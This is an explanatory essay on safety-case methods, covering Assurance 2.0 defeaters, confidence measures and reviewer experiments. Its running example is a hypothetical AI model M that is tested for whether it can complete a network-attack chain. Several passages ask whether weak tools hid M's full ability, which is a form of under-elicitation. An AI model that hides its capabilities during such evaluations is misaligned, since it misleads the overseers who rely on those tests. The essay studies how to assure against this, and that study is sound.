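In Assurance 2.0, evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first supports a claim about what somebody measured, and the second, usually a substitution, turns it into a claim about something useful. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a Second World War example. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. There were 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the counts came only from aircraft that had survived, they showed where an aircraft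 could take hits and still get home. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where there were no holes, although the counts seemed to favour the fuselage.

To judge the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which express how strongly evidence supports a claim. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

log [ P(E|C) / P(E|¬C) ]

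Here E is the evidence, C is the claim and ¬C is its denial. P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is positive when the evidence is more likely if the claim is true, negative when it is more likely if the claim is false, and zero when it is equally likely either way. By Bayes' rule, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the odds on C after seeing E to the odds before. The probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C|E), does not measure the weight of the evidence, since it can be high simply because the reader was already confident in the claim.

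One example is a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct. The developers have checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have changed a little since then. An oracle that is wrong about the new requirements could have passed the old checks as easily as a correct one, so this evidence has no weight. The developers need to find out more about the oracle and the changes.

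The same calculation for M shows how much the doubt about the testers' tools matters. Let C be the claim that M can never complete the chain and, for simplicity, let ¬C be the claim that it succeeds in 5% of attempts. Fifty failures are certain under C and have a probability of about 0.077 under ¬C, so the ratio is 13 and Good's measure, in base 10, is about 1.1. A reader who started at even odds should be 93% confident in C. Now suppose that, if M does have the ability, there is a 50% chance that poor tools prevented it from ever succeeding. The probability of fifty failures under ¬C rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.077 ≈ 0.54, the ratio drops to 1.9, and the reader should be only 65% confident. Further runs of the same kind barely help, because the ratio can never exceed 2.

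Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar conclusion in general terms. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but unsurprising if the claim is also true. After many successful tests, another success is expected, so they suggest adding a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis.

Assurance 2.0 does not require numbers when weighing evidence, and accepts judgements such as "low" and "high". The main benefit of the exercise is that the assessor has to think about how the evidence would look if the claim were false. For example, "passed N tests" sounds like evidence of reliability, but almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. The claim should say that there were N successive demands without failure and no other failures.

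Sceptics doubt that people can judge such probabilities even roughly. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Most of them thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which cannot be right. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that people were judging which claim the description supported better, and that assessors need this skill. Their reply has some merit, but the same instinct can mislead an assessor. Nothing in the description suggests that Linda works in a bank, so someone who accepts the combined claim accepts half of it without evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for every part of a combined claim.

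### From a vague doubt to a resolved one

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) allow a doubt to start out as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". Whoever has the doubt attaches it to the suspicious part of the assurance case, which may be a claim, a piece of evidence, the justification for a step or another defeater. Someone then has to investigate, and may either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or sharpen it into a specific defeater, such as "the justification for this step is inadequate", and develop a sub-case below it. The sub-case is a small argument with its own claims and evidence, and it can end in three ways.

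If the sub-case shows that the defeater is false, the defeater is refuted and the original argument stands. Refuting a defeater can involve a second defeater aimed at the first one or at something in its sub-case. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against simply negating the defeater. If the claim is "the bulb works" and the defeater is "the bulb does not work", replying "it is not true that the bulb does not work" adds no information. The reply has to bring in a new consideration.

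If the sub-case shows that the defeater is true, the defeater is sustained and the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system. After the change, the defeater no longer applies, but the developers can keep it as a comment with a note on what changed, or rewrite its sub-case to show why it fails against the new version. Either record helps later reviewers, who are likely to have the same doubt.

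The third possibility is to accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby grade these doubts by risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by consequences. A significant doubt poses too much risk by itself to be accepted. Minor doubts are tolerable individually but could add up, so ten might be acceptable and a hundred not. Negligible doubts are harmless even together. Experts set the threshold and estimate the risks on a best-efforts basis, which gives a company that wants to launch plenty of leeway to accept doubts.

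Bloomfield and Rushby considered having reviewers tick each step they accept. They chose instead to treat every step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, because a defeater records the reason for the disagreement. The drawback is that the record doesn't distinguish a reviewer who checked a step and agreed with it from one who never read it. Under this rule, QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod without reading BAE's reports would have looked like agreement. Reviewers can easily tick steps they haven't read, too, but a missing tick at least prompts someone to ask why it is missing.

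Assurance 2.0 depends heavily on how hard people search for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a separate team build a counter-case, an argument that the top-level claim is false. The counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. A fully independent team might structure its argument so differently that many of its objections are irrelevant to the original case, and in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet evaluated the idea. They also draw doubts from published standards. In a case for a drone, they add each unmet objective of a relevant standard as a defeater.

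### How an open doubt spreads

In Assurance 2.0, each claim is true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" covers anything incomplete or in dispute. The rules assign these values from the bottom of the argument tree upwards.

| Kind of claim | Its value |
| --- | --- |
| Assumption, with a stated justification | True |
| Claim or defeater with no sub-case | Unsupported |
| Defeater accepted as residual doubt | False |
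| Claim about what somebody measured | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence weighs strongly for it, false if strongly against, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim resting on sub-claims | True if all the sub-claims and any side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| Claim with an ordinary defeater attached | Unchanged if the defeater is false, otherwise unsupported |

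The claim about what the evidence means also depends on the measured claim and any side claims below it being true. A defeater that points to the justification for a step affects the claim that the step supports.

A defeater takes effect as soon as someone attaches it. Even a vague doubt with no argument or evidence behind it makes its target, and every claim that depends on that target, unsupported, however much evidence there is for the target. This rule is strict, but it makes doubts hard to overlook. In an ordinary claim tree, a reviewer can note a doubt in the margin without changing how well supported the top-level claim looks.

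When a sub-claim is false, the rules treat the claim above it as unsupported rather than false. A step in a safety case establishes only that the claim above is true if its sub-claims are true. If one of them is false, the claim above may still be true for some other reason. Concluding that it is false would be the mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a street may also be wet without rain because someone has washed a car.

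The rules also do not propagate doubt downwards. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake near the top may mean that everything below supports the wrong claim, but they see no way to calculate which parts need to change. Similarly, the company could not have learned from these rules that restricting M's sub-claim (a) affected the test runs on the other branch.

### The electric light

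In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an electrician has fitted a new light and somebody wants assurance that it works. Their case is a positive argument with one defeater, roughly as follows.

- Claim: the light is OK.
  - The bulb is OK, the switch is OK and the wiring is OK.
  - Side claim: these are the only things to consider.
    - Defeater: they are not enough, because a part may work now and fail soon.
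      - The bulb works now but will wear out.
        - Exact defeater: the bulb has a long life.
          - Evidence: it is an LED. (For an ordinary bulb, a label promising 10,000 hours would do.)
      - The switch works now but will fail soon.
      - The wiring works now but will fail soon.

The defeater attached to the side claim is exploratory. It raises a concern but does not negate the side claim, so if it is true, the side claim becomes unsupported rather than false. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim it points to, so if one is true, the other is false, and if the defeater is unsupported, so is its target.

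Because the bulb is an LED, "the bulb has a long life" is true, which makes "the bulb will wear out" false. Nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so those two possibilities are unsupported. Any one of the three, if true, would sustain the exploratory defeater. None is true, but two are still open, so the defeater is unsupported. The side claim and "the light is OK" are therefore unsupported too. The original argument left out how long the light should keep working, so the sensible response is to rewrite the claim to include a period of time and a pattern of use.

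Exact defeaters also allow eliminative arguments in Assurance 2.0. The author attaches the exact defeater "the light is faulty" to the claim "the light is OK", lists the ways the light could be faulty, and refutes each one. If the defeater is false, the original claim is true.

The published rules do not quite deliver this result. A list of alternatives makes the claim above it true if any of them is true, and leaves it unsupported otherwise. So if the author refutes a faulty bulb, a faulty switch and faulty wiring, "the light is faulty" becomes unsupported, and so does "the light is OK". Concluding that the light is OK would again be denying the antecedent, since a blown fuse would also make it faulty. The inference works only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that "false" may pass upwards when the list and the claim are equivalent, but their software does not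 interpret the wording of claims and so cannot check whether they are. They recommend using an exact defeater in such cases. Here, that would mean supporting "the light is not faulty" with a positive argument, which was the original task. Both kinds of argument need someone to show that the list is complete.

### One open doubt about M

Suppose the testers have repeated M's runs from inside the target and M has failed every time. Suppose also that the company has settled every doubt except UC3b, that the tests did not draw out M's full ability. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would attach this defeater to the justification for the step from the test results to sub-claim (b), that M cannot complete the chain from the first break-in onwards.

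The defeater has no sub-case yet, so it is unsupported. That makes (b) unsupported, although it remains true that M failed all its runs. Sub-claim (a) is unaffected. The top-level claim needs both (a) and (b), so it is also unsupported, and the case stays open until someone addresses the issue with M's tools.

If the testers give M better tools and it completes the chain, the defeater is true. Under the ordinary rule, (b) is still only unsupported, but the successful run is also direct evidence against (b), and recording it as such makes (b) false. The top-level claim remains unsupported, because success on a test network does not prove that M could carry out a serious attack on a defended one. It was also unsupported before the experiment, when the company knew much less. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that readers have to look at the defeater itself to learn whether "unsupported"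 means that work is unfinished or that the argument has failed.

If better tools make no difference, the company can argue that the defeater is false. The rules then restore (b) and the top-level claim to true. A sceptical reviewer may reply that the new tools were also inadequate and attach a defeater to that argument. The same difficulty then recurs one level down, and deciding when to stop is purely a matter of judgement.

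The company could also accept the defeater as residual doubt. The rules treat an accepted doubt as false, so the top-level claim becomes true, and a decision-maker who looks only at the values could not tell whether the doubt had been accepted or refuted. This doubt affects nearly all the evidence for M, so grading it as minor seems hard to justify, but the rules cannot prevent the company from doing so.

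### Should the whole argument be negative?

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather establish that a system is safe than that it is not unsafe. They compare this to constructive logic, in which ruling out the denial of a claim does not prove the claim. They don't apply the principle strictly, because nobody can be certain of having identified every hazard. They concede that an argument that goes through a list of hazards amounts to "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe". They therefore use ordinary logic, in which "safe" and "not unsafe" are equivalent, and keep the positive form as an informal preference.

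A finished safety case has to help someone decide, and Bloomfield and colleagues quote their colleague Shankar's remark that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". An author can also game a method that relies on the number of doubts resolved by adding trivially different ones. Even so, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that some people find a negative argument more persuasive, and that trying to refute a claim can help a team that is struggling to support it.

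Goodenough and colleagues' case for eliminative argumentation, made years before Assurance 2.0 existed, contains an answer to this preference for positive arguments. If a successful test counts only when it removes a doubt that someone can name, a positive argument also depends on elimination but leaves it unstated. The concession about hazards is consistent with this view. In practice the methods are now fairly close, since newer eliminative arguments can also contain sub-claims.

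For M, the case for the negative form is stronger than Bloomfield and Rushby's preference for the positive form suggests. They say that a safety case can only set out reasons for safety that were already part of the system's design, and that finding such reasons afterwards may be infeasible for machine learning, which lacks the necessary structure. Nobody designed M to be unable to attack a network, so its safety case lacks such a reason, and calling the argument positive would not supply one.

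In an eliminative argument, resolved doubts have to stay because their removal supports the claim, whereas Assurance 2.0 turns them into commentary that the software can hide. Bloomfield and colleagues offer this option partly for people who think reviewers should read a case independently of its developers. Their concern is reasonable, since a long list of answered doubts may lead a reviewer to think only about those. A reviewer could first read the argument with the doubts hidden, then list their own doubts and compare them with the recorded ones.

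### GSN's version and the software

GSN users can also record doubts, using the dialectic notation that SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists among the additions. *Dialectic Extension*, a guide to writing GSN cases as text files, explains that a counter goal or counter solution challenges another element, and that users can mark that element, or a link between elements, as defeated.

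According to Bloomfield and colleagues, GSN's challenges do much the same job as their defeaters. The main difference is that GSN has no "unsupported" value and no fixed rules for how far a defeat spreads. The standard leaves that to expert judgement, expects authors to rework the argument, and lets them decide whether to keep the old challenges. Judgement may work well in a small case that one team knows thoroughly, but automatic rules help in a large one because nobody has to remember which claims depend on the one in doubt.

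Clarissa is a set of tools that adds Assurance 2.0 to ASCE, a program Adelard sells for drawing and managing assurance cases. Honeywell led the Clarissa project with Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas, and DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded it. Clarissa checks whether an argument is complete and shows which parts are still open. It can also add up the doubts in a case to estimate confidence, although Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, put indefeasibility and the examination of doubts first. Another tool drafts parts of a case automatically, and slides from NCC Group (2024), which owns Adelard, list possible defeaters among that tool's inputs.

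The completeness check does not depend on what the sentences in the boxes mean. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) try to analyse that meaning in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. For each box, the case's author records an object, a property and an environment, such as the software of the ArduCopter drone, "fit for purpose" and the drone's intended surroundings. Clarissa then translates the case into a logic program for a reasoning engine called s(CASP), which can explain why it cannot prove a claim. The engine distinguishes a claim it can disprove from one it merely cannot prove, as the rules for defeaters require. Murugesan and colleagues were also exploring ways to identify defeaters automatically.

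In 2024 the Clarissa software could not yet apply all the rules. Bloomfield and colleagues noted that it did not support refutational reasoning, so it could assess claims as true or unsupported but not as false. Users could manually mark a defeater as addressed, but the software could not work out from the sub-case that the defeater was false, which left exact defeaters of little use. SRI International lists tools for defeaters and residual doubts in its description of Clarissa, and Adelard advertises a version of ASCE that follows Assurance 2.0, but it is unclear from these descriptions whether the software can now work out that a defeater is false.

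## How much confidence a list of answered doubts justifies

If the company answers all seven defeaters in M's case, the count becomes 7|7, and the top-level claim becomes true under Assurance 2.0's rules. But M may be unusually good at breaking into a kind of system that the test network did not contain, such as an old email server. No defeater on the list covers that possibility, so the seven answers provide no evidence against it.

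### Doubts that nobody listed

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen criticised believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. People can only compare the hypotheses they have thought of, so the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". To believe it, they also need a reason to think the truth was among the candidates. The same limit applies to a safety case, because ruling out the listed ways a claim could be false helps only if the list is likely to include the real problem.

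Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have often lacked good reason to think they had considered every serious alternative to their theories. His main examples are theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that particles from all over a parent's body collect in the eggs and sperm. On Stanford's account, he never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, though he was neither careless nor short of time. Safety engineers are usually better placed than Darwin was, since they have already seen most of the ways a pump can fail, but nobody has comparable experience with language models.

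John Earman defended eliminative induction in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), arguing that people can sometimes eliminate whole classes of rivals at once. Physicists testing general relativity described a wide class of theories of gravity with ten numbers. One precise measurement could then rule out every theory with the wrong value for one of them, including theories that nobody had written down. This worked because they had good arguments that any plausible theory belonged to the class. M's developers could similarly rule out every unaided attack over a network by cutting off M's network access, whereas ability tests rule out much less.

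### What safety engineers reply

Assurance 2.0 addresses this with a side claim that the list is complete, which needs its own evidence. For a list of hazards, Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, suggests that this evidence should describe the method of hazard analysis, the care people took over it and how well the method has worked before. All of that may be available for an aircraft. M's developers could describe their method and the care they took, but the method would have no track record.

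Hazard analysts also have systematic ways of searching for problems. In a hazard and operability study, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team considers each flow in a plant and asks what would happen if it stopped, was too high or ran backwards. A reviewer can similarly go through a claim tree and ask how each box could be wrong. Rushby wants assurance tools to offer systematic ways of proposing defeaters, although he doesn't find the distinction between rebutting, undercutting and undermining very helpful. Fixed prompts ensure that someone asks about every box, but the person answering may not know enough to see the problem.

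Bloomfield and Rushby also use indefeasibility to decide when developers and evaluators can stop searching for defeaters. Rushby accepts that people can search with more or less rigour, but writes that he does not see how to measure the difference, and recommends searching "as rigorously as feasible". Someone comparing two finished cases therefore can't use this standard to tell which team searched harder.

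Rushby also argues that the standard makes sense only where both the system and its surroundings are predictable, because near-complete insight isn't credible otherwise. Aviation works to keep both predictable, but nobody has imposed similar constraints on M. For example, the US regulator requires aircraft systems to be deterministic, and manufacturers may use as many as 30 separately certified control laws where one adaptive law could do the job.

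### Weighing doubts instead of counting them

Counting every eliminated defeater equally can mislead even about the doubts that are on the list. Suppose an assessor initially gives the claim about M an 80% chance of being true and divides the other 20% like this:

| Way the claim could be false | Chance before any checks |
| --- | --- |
| Poor tools held M back | 10% |
| M succeeds too rarely for the tests to show it | 4% |
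| The scoring program missed a success | 0.5% |
| The testers ran the wrong version | 0.5% |
| Something that nobody has listed | 5% |

For simplicity, assume that only one of these can be true and that each check is conclusive. If the company rules out the scoring error and the wrong version, the count is 2|4, and the claim's probability rises from 80% to 80/99, or 81%. If it instead rules out the poor tools and the rare successes, the count is still 2|4, but the probability rises to 80/86, or 93%.

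Splitting a doubt into several changes the count and nothing else. The company could replace "wrong version" with four defeaters, for the wrong model file, the wrong settings, the wrong instructions and the wrong date. The two easy checks would then produce a count of 5|7 instead of 2|4, but the probability would stay at 81% because the four new doubts together account for the same 0.5% as the original. An author might do this to be thorough or to make the case look better.

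The Bayesian version also works with imperfect checks. If trying better tools would miss the problem one time in five, the 10% shrinks to 2%. If the other three listed doubts are eliminated, the claim's probability is 80/87, or 92%.

It cannot supply the figure in the last row, though. If the company conclusively rules out all four listed doubts, the probability of the claim reaches 94%, and that of an unlisted problem rises from 5% to about 6%. A more pessimistic assessor who started with 20% for unlisted problems and 65% for the claim would reach only 76% after the same checks. The two assessors agree about every doubt on the list and disagree only about how likely the list is to have missed a problem.

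### Adding up doubts along the tree

Most safety cases have many steps, and small doubts accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a simple rule for combining them. The doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. If a step is deductive, the parent claim can be false only if at least one of its sub-claims or its side claim is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances that each is false, so the doubt in the parent claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its sub-claims and side claim.

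Take a step with three sub-claims, at confidences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99, and a side claim at 0.97 that the list of sub-claims is complete:

- Doubt in the parent: at most 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.11
- Confidence in the parent: at least 0.89
- Confidence that all four are true, if they are independent: 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.894

Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts give close answers because the doubts are small. For five sub-claims and a side claim at 0.90 each, multiplying gives 0.53, while adding the doubts and subtracting the total from 1 gives 0.40. The advantage of adding is that it doesn't require showing that the premises are independent, which they often aren't. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, two kinds of separation between programs both rely on the same operating system kernel.

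They expect any good estimate to lie between the two answers, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee this. If one underlying mistake would make all four premises false, the premises will tend to be true together, and the chance that all four hold could be as high as 0.95, the confidence in the weakest premise.

The side claim about completeness enters the sum like any other premise. If the assessor has no idea whether the list is complete and lowers confidence in that claim from 0.97 to 0.5, the guaranteed confidence in the parent drops from 0.89 to 0.42. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from trials with such numbers that all the premises of a step need similar confidence. Testing three sub-claims carefully is therefore rather wasteful if nobody has examined the fourth premise.

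The rule understates confidence in large arguments. If every step has four premises and each item of evidence has a confidence of 0.99, the confidence after one level is 0.96. After four levels, with 256 items of evidence, multiplying the confidences gives less than 0.1 and summing the doubts gives zero. Airliners are far safer than this suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this generic calculation ignores backup systems, and that aircraft control software recalculates many times a second, which corrects small errors. They would use the numbers to compare versions of a case and find its weak branches, and leave the final verdict to human judgement.

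They reason similarly about residual doubts, deriving that the chance that an accepted claim is false is at most the combined chance of the accepted doubts. The derivation assumes that the developers have correctly identified all the residual doubts, and the incompleteness objection applies to that assumption too.

### From moderate confidence to a safety record

Aviation manages with less than certainty by combining the safety case with a record of safe use. Suppose c is the confidence that a system has no fault that could cause a critical failure, and f is the chance of such a failure on each use if it does have one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the chance of n uses without a critical failure as:

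c + (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink however long the system is in service. Nobody knows f, but Strigini and Povyakalo worked out the worst case. If c is above 0.9 and the system has completed more than a tenth of the n uses without failure, its chance of completing the rest is well above 0.9. A new type of airliner can therefore enter service with a few aircraft and extend its record about six months at a time.

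This means the assurance case only has to justify a confidence of 0.9, rather than 0.999999999. Someone still has to judge whether 0.9 is justified, and that judgement depends on how well people searched for faults. The method also relies on airlines reporting failures promptly, whereas M's developer might never find out if a criminal used M for a successful attack.

### What fifty failures leave open for M

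M's 50 failures leave open any success rate up to about 6%, since at 5.8% the chance of 50 independent failures is still 5%. An attacker can try more than once, and at 5.8% per attempt, twelve attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

The same runs can be strong or weak evidence that M cannot do the task, depending on how often M would succeed if it could. The table assumes even prior odds between M never succeeding and M succeeding at one particular rate.

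| M's success rate, if it can do it | Chance of 50 failures | Probability that M never succeeds, after 50 failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.00001 | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.08 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.61 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 51% |

Fifty failed attempts nearly rule out an attack method that succeeds one time in five, but they are almost no evidence against one that succeeds one time in a thousand. Whether a one-in-a-thousand success rate matters depends on how many attempts an attacker can make.

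These numbers all describe M under the conditions of the test. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After 50 failures, there is about a 4% chance that M's success rate in the test is above 6%. If the assessor also thinks there is a 20% chance that poor tools held M back, the two doubts add up to 24%, which guarantees only 76% confidence that M would succeed in at most 6% of attempts with good tools.

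### Formulas that hide missing evidence

Many researchers have proposed more elaborate ways of calculating confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from the claims and evidence it depends on, and most of the others used theories that treat uncertainty separately from disbelief. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then varied them to check whether the results stayed believable. They found implausible results for nine techniques. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the study found them for all twelve, but Graydon and Holloway had no worked example they could use to test the other three fairly.

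In one variation, a system had 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them changed from good to very bad. The calculated support for the claim that the developers had dealt with all the hazards fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the evidence about the other twenty outweighed the bad result. Six of the techniques allowed good evidence to mask bad or missing evidence. A manager who relied on the calculated number might never investigate the bad result.

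Graydon and Holloway then took the same system with the same bad result and merged nineteen of the hazards into one. The calculated support fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although nobody had learned anything new about the system. The count of eliminated defeaters has the same defect, because it also depends on an arbitrary decision about how to divide up the doubts.

In a third example, a Bayesian network included the assessor's confidence that the hazard analysis was complete. Raising this to 99.9% gave 90% confidence that the system was safe, and lowering it to 0.1% still gave 86%. Someone with so little confidence in the hazard analysis should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

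The sum of doubts does better on two of these examples, because one very bad branch, or near-total distrust of the completeness claim, reduces the guaranteed confidence to almost nothing. The sum can still depend on how an author divides hazards, if assessors give every box the same small doubt whatever its size. Bloomfield and Rushby said they intended to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their tools were finished.

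Counterexamples show that a technique can fail but not how often, and Graydon and Holloway are careful not to claim otherwise. They argue that the inventors have to show that their methods work, and the evidence was slight. One technique had an experiment with 31 master's students, but the same data were used to set the formula's parameters and to test it. Another had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts, after watching a presentation about the approach, agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests, such as whether different assessors reach similar answers and whether systems with low scores have more accidents.

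### Putting defeaters into the calculation

Few of these methods had any place for defeaters. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, sets out what a calculation that includes them should do. This depends on how defeaters affect confidence, and he distinguishes three views. On the eliminative view, answering a defeater adds support for the claim, so an author can in principle reach full belief in a claim with no positive evidence. On the deductive view, answering a defeater only restores the confidence it removed. On the strict view, any unanswered defeater, however weak, defeats the claim completely.

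The Bayesian example above is consistent with the deductive view on one point, because ruling out a doubt can't raise confidence in the claim by more than the probability that the doubt was true. Ruling out a 0.5% doubt adds at most 0.5 percentage points. The eliminative view becomes reasonable when the defeaters cover every way the claim could be false, because ruling them all out then proves the claim, but the defeaters for most claims about M are not that complete.

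Diemert gives eleven rules for the calculation. He and his colleagues published twelve in 2024, and he later dropped one as redundant. A credible new defeater must lower belief in the claim it attacks, and answering it must never lower that belief. Full belief is possible only when every defeater has an answer. Authors must be able to give some defeaters more weight than others, which the original count did not allow, and to assign a number to the ones they leave unanswered. These rules are sensible, but they all concern defeaters that somebody has already written down. Elsewhere Diemert requires any method of assessing confidence to define when the assessment is finished, and notes that no explicit criteria exist for when to stop looking for defeaters.

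Diemert tries the rules on part of a safety case for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The main claim is that the system doesn't make the car less safe while it is switched off. On his scale, 0 means certainly false, 0.5 means undecided and 1 means certainly true, and the main claim comes out at 0.67. One of the two branches below it is the claim that the system can affect the car only through the brakes and the engine. The only defeater for that branch is that the system may interact with the car's electronics in unintended ways. Diemert gives this defeater a belief of 0.20, and the calculation gives the branch 0.80.

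This result is hard to reconcile with the deductive view, which Diemert says he is using. On that view, confidence in the claim should stay near 0.5, because the only thing in its favour is that its one listed defeater seems unlikely. An earlier version of the example gave an overall confidence of 0.39. Diemert changed the example to make it clearer, so the difference between 0.39 and 0.67 needn't be a mistake, but someone who sees only the final number can't tell how much his choices contributed to it.

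Diemert and Weber (2025) address part of this problem with *Certus*, a small programming language in which authors write their confidence in words and state how it passes up the tree. "High", for example, fully covers values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers those just outside. An author can write a rule such as "if the evidence is better than high, count it as high", which Diemert and Weber use for a code inspection that could not justify more by itself. They also cap the confidence that a claim can gain from one answered defeater at "high", because the answer can show only so much without other evidence. Before calculating anything, the software checks the author's rules against the twelve rules for defeaters.

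A reader can inspect these rules more easily than the formulas in a Bayesian network, and a cap is a sensible precaution. The choice of "high" is still a judgement, and an author who wanted to launch M could write more generous rules that pass every check. Diemert and Weber describe their version as a proof of concept and say that studies have not yet shown its results to be trustworthy. Diemert's thesis examines whether Certus is stable, handles large arguments and responds sensibly to changed inputs. A calculation can meet all three criteria and still produce high confidence in a case that omits an important defeater.

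### Estimating what a search missed

Theory can establish where a doubt belongs in an argument, which claims it affects and how much confidence an answer could restore at most, but it can't show that the people who made the list were good at finding doubts. That requires collecting evidence about those people and their methods.

Software engineers have borrowed a method from ecologists that can estimate how many defeaters a list has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one team lists 12 defeaters for a safety case, another lists 10 and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find. Teams with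 the same training tend to think of the same defeaters, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

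## Experiments with people: does listing counter-arguments improve judgement?

The most direct test of defeaters would give many reviewers the same safety case with the same planted flaws, add defeaters to some copies, and count the real flaws and false alarms each reviewer reports. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or one that tests whether reviewers find more planted flaws with eliminative argumentation than with GSN or CAE. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers, including some from neighbouring fields, to design a template for recording defeaters. They say the use of defeaters to review finished safety cases has been overlooked, and they leave user studies of the template to future work.

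A good experiment would need at least three groups. One would read a plain claim tree, a second would read the same tree and write its own defeaters, and a third would receive the author's defeaters with the answers. The experimenters should plant flaws in the tree, including some that the author's list doesn't cover, because a long list of answered doubts may discourage reviewers from looking further.

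The study would also need many reviewers. Suppose a case contains ten planted flaws and reviewers of the plain tree find four on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of one flaw, the study needs about 64 reviewers in each group, or 192 in total. The difficulty of recruiting that many qualified people for a day may be why nobody has done it.

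### Finding flaws in documents

William Greenwell and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, had two people read each of three industrial safety cases and look for faulty reasoning. The readers found fallacies in all three, but the two readers of a case often found different ones, which probably means that both missed many more. The exercise had no comparison group and no known total of flaws, so it can't show how good the readers were. It does suggest that one careful reader is not enough, whatever notation the safety case uses.

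There is a little evidence about the effect of notation. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether notation affects the structure of the safety arguments people produce, and in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. The experiment concerned people who write arguments, and reviewers may react differently. In security risk assessment, an online experiment tested how well 61 professionals, with nine years' experience on average, understood risks presented as tables or as two kinds of diagram. They understood the tables best, and text labels made the diagrams easier to follow. However, understanding an argument does not ensure that a reader will notice what is missing from it.

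*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) presents a prose format and a table format for assurance arguments, but does not test which is better. The designs draw on research suggesting that readers who know little about a subject benefit from text that spells out every step, while knowledgeable readers can do better when they have to fill some gaps themselves. If this applies to safety cases, a full record of doubts and answers may help a newcomer more than a specialist. Heavner and Holloway also warn that repeating information can give readers more confidence in an argument than it deserves. A defeater record repeats a good deal, since it contains the claim, the doubt about it and then the reasons it holds after all.

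The closest controlled evidence on finding flaws comes from software engineering. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili (1995) asked 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to find faults in documents that specify what a program must do. Some students read however they liked, some used a general checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a set of steps for finding one class of fault, with a different scenario for each team member.

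The scenario teams found the largest share of the faults, and they missed no more of the faults that their scenarios did not cover than the other teams did. Students with checklists did no better than students who read as they liked. Porter and Votta later got similar results with professional developers, but some other researchers who repeated the experiment found no advantage for scenarios.

This experiment measured how many real flaws people found, which is what matters for safety reviewers, but the documents were short and the participants were mostly students. Whether the results apply to defeaters also depends on how a team uses them. If every reviewer asks of every box "could this be false, is the evidence bad, does the step follow?", the questions work like the experiment's checklist, which did not help. Defeaters might do better if one reviewer looked only for weak inferences and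 another only for unreliable evidence, but nobody has tested that with safety cases.

### Asking people to consider the opposite

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, recruited students with strong views for or against the death penalty. The students read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. Without special instructions, they rated the study that agreed with them as better research and became more extreme in their views. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible didn't help. The bias disappeared when the instructions told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

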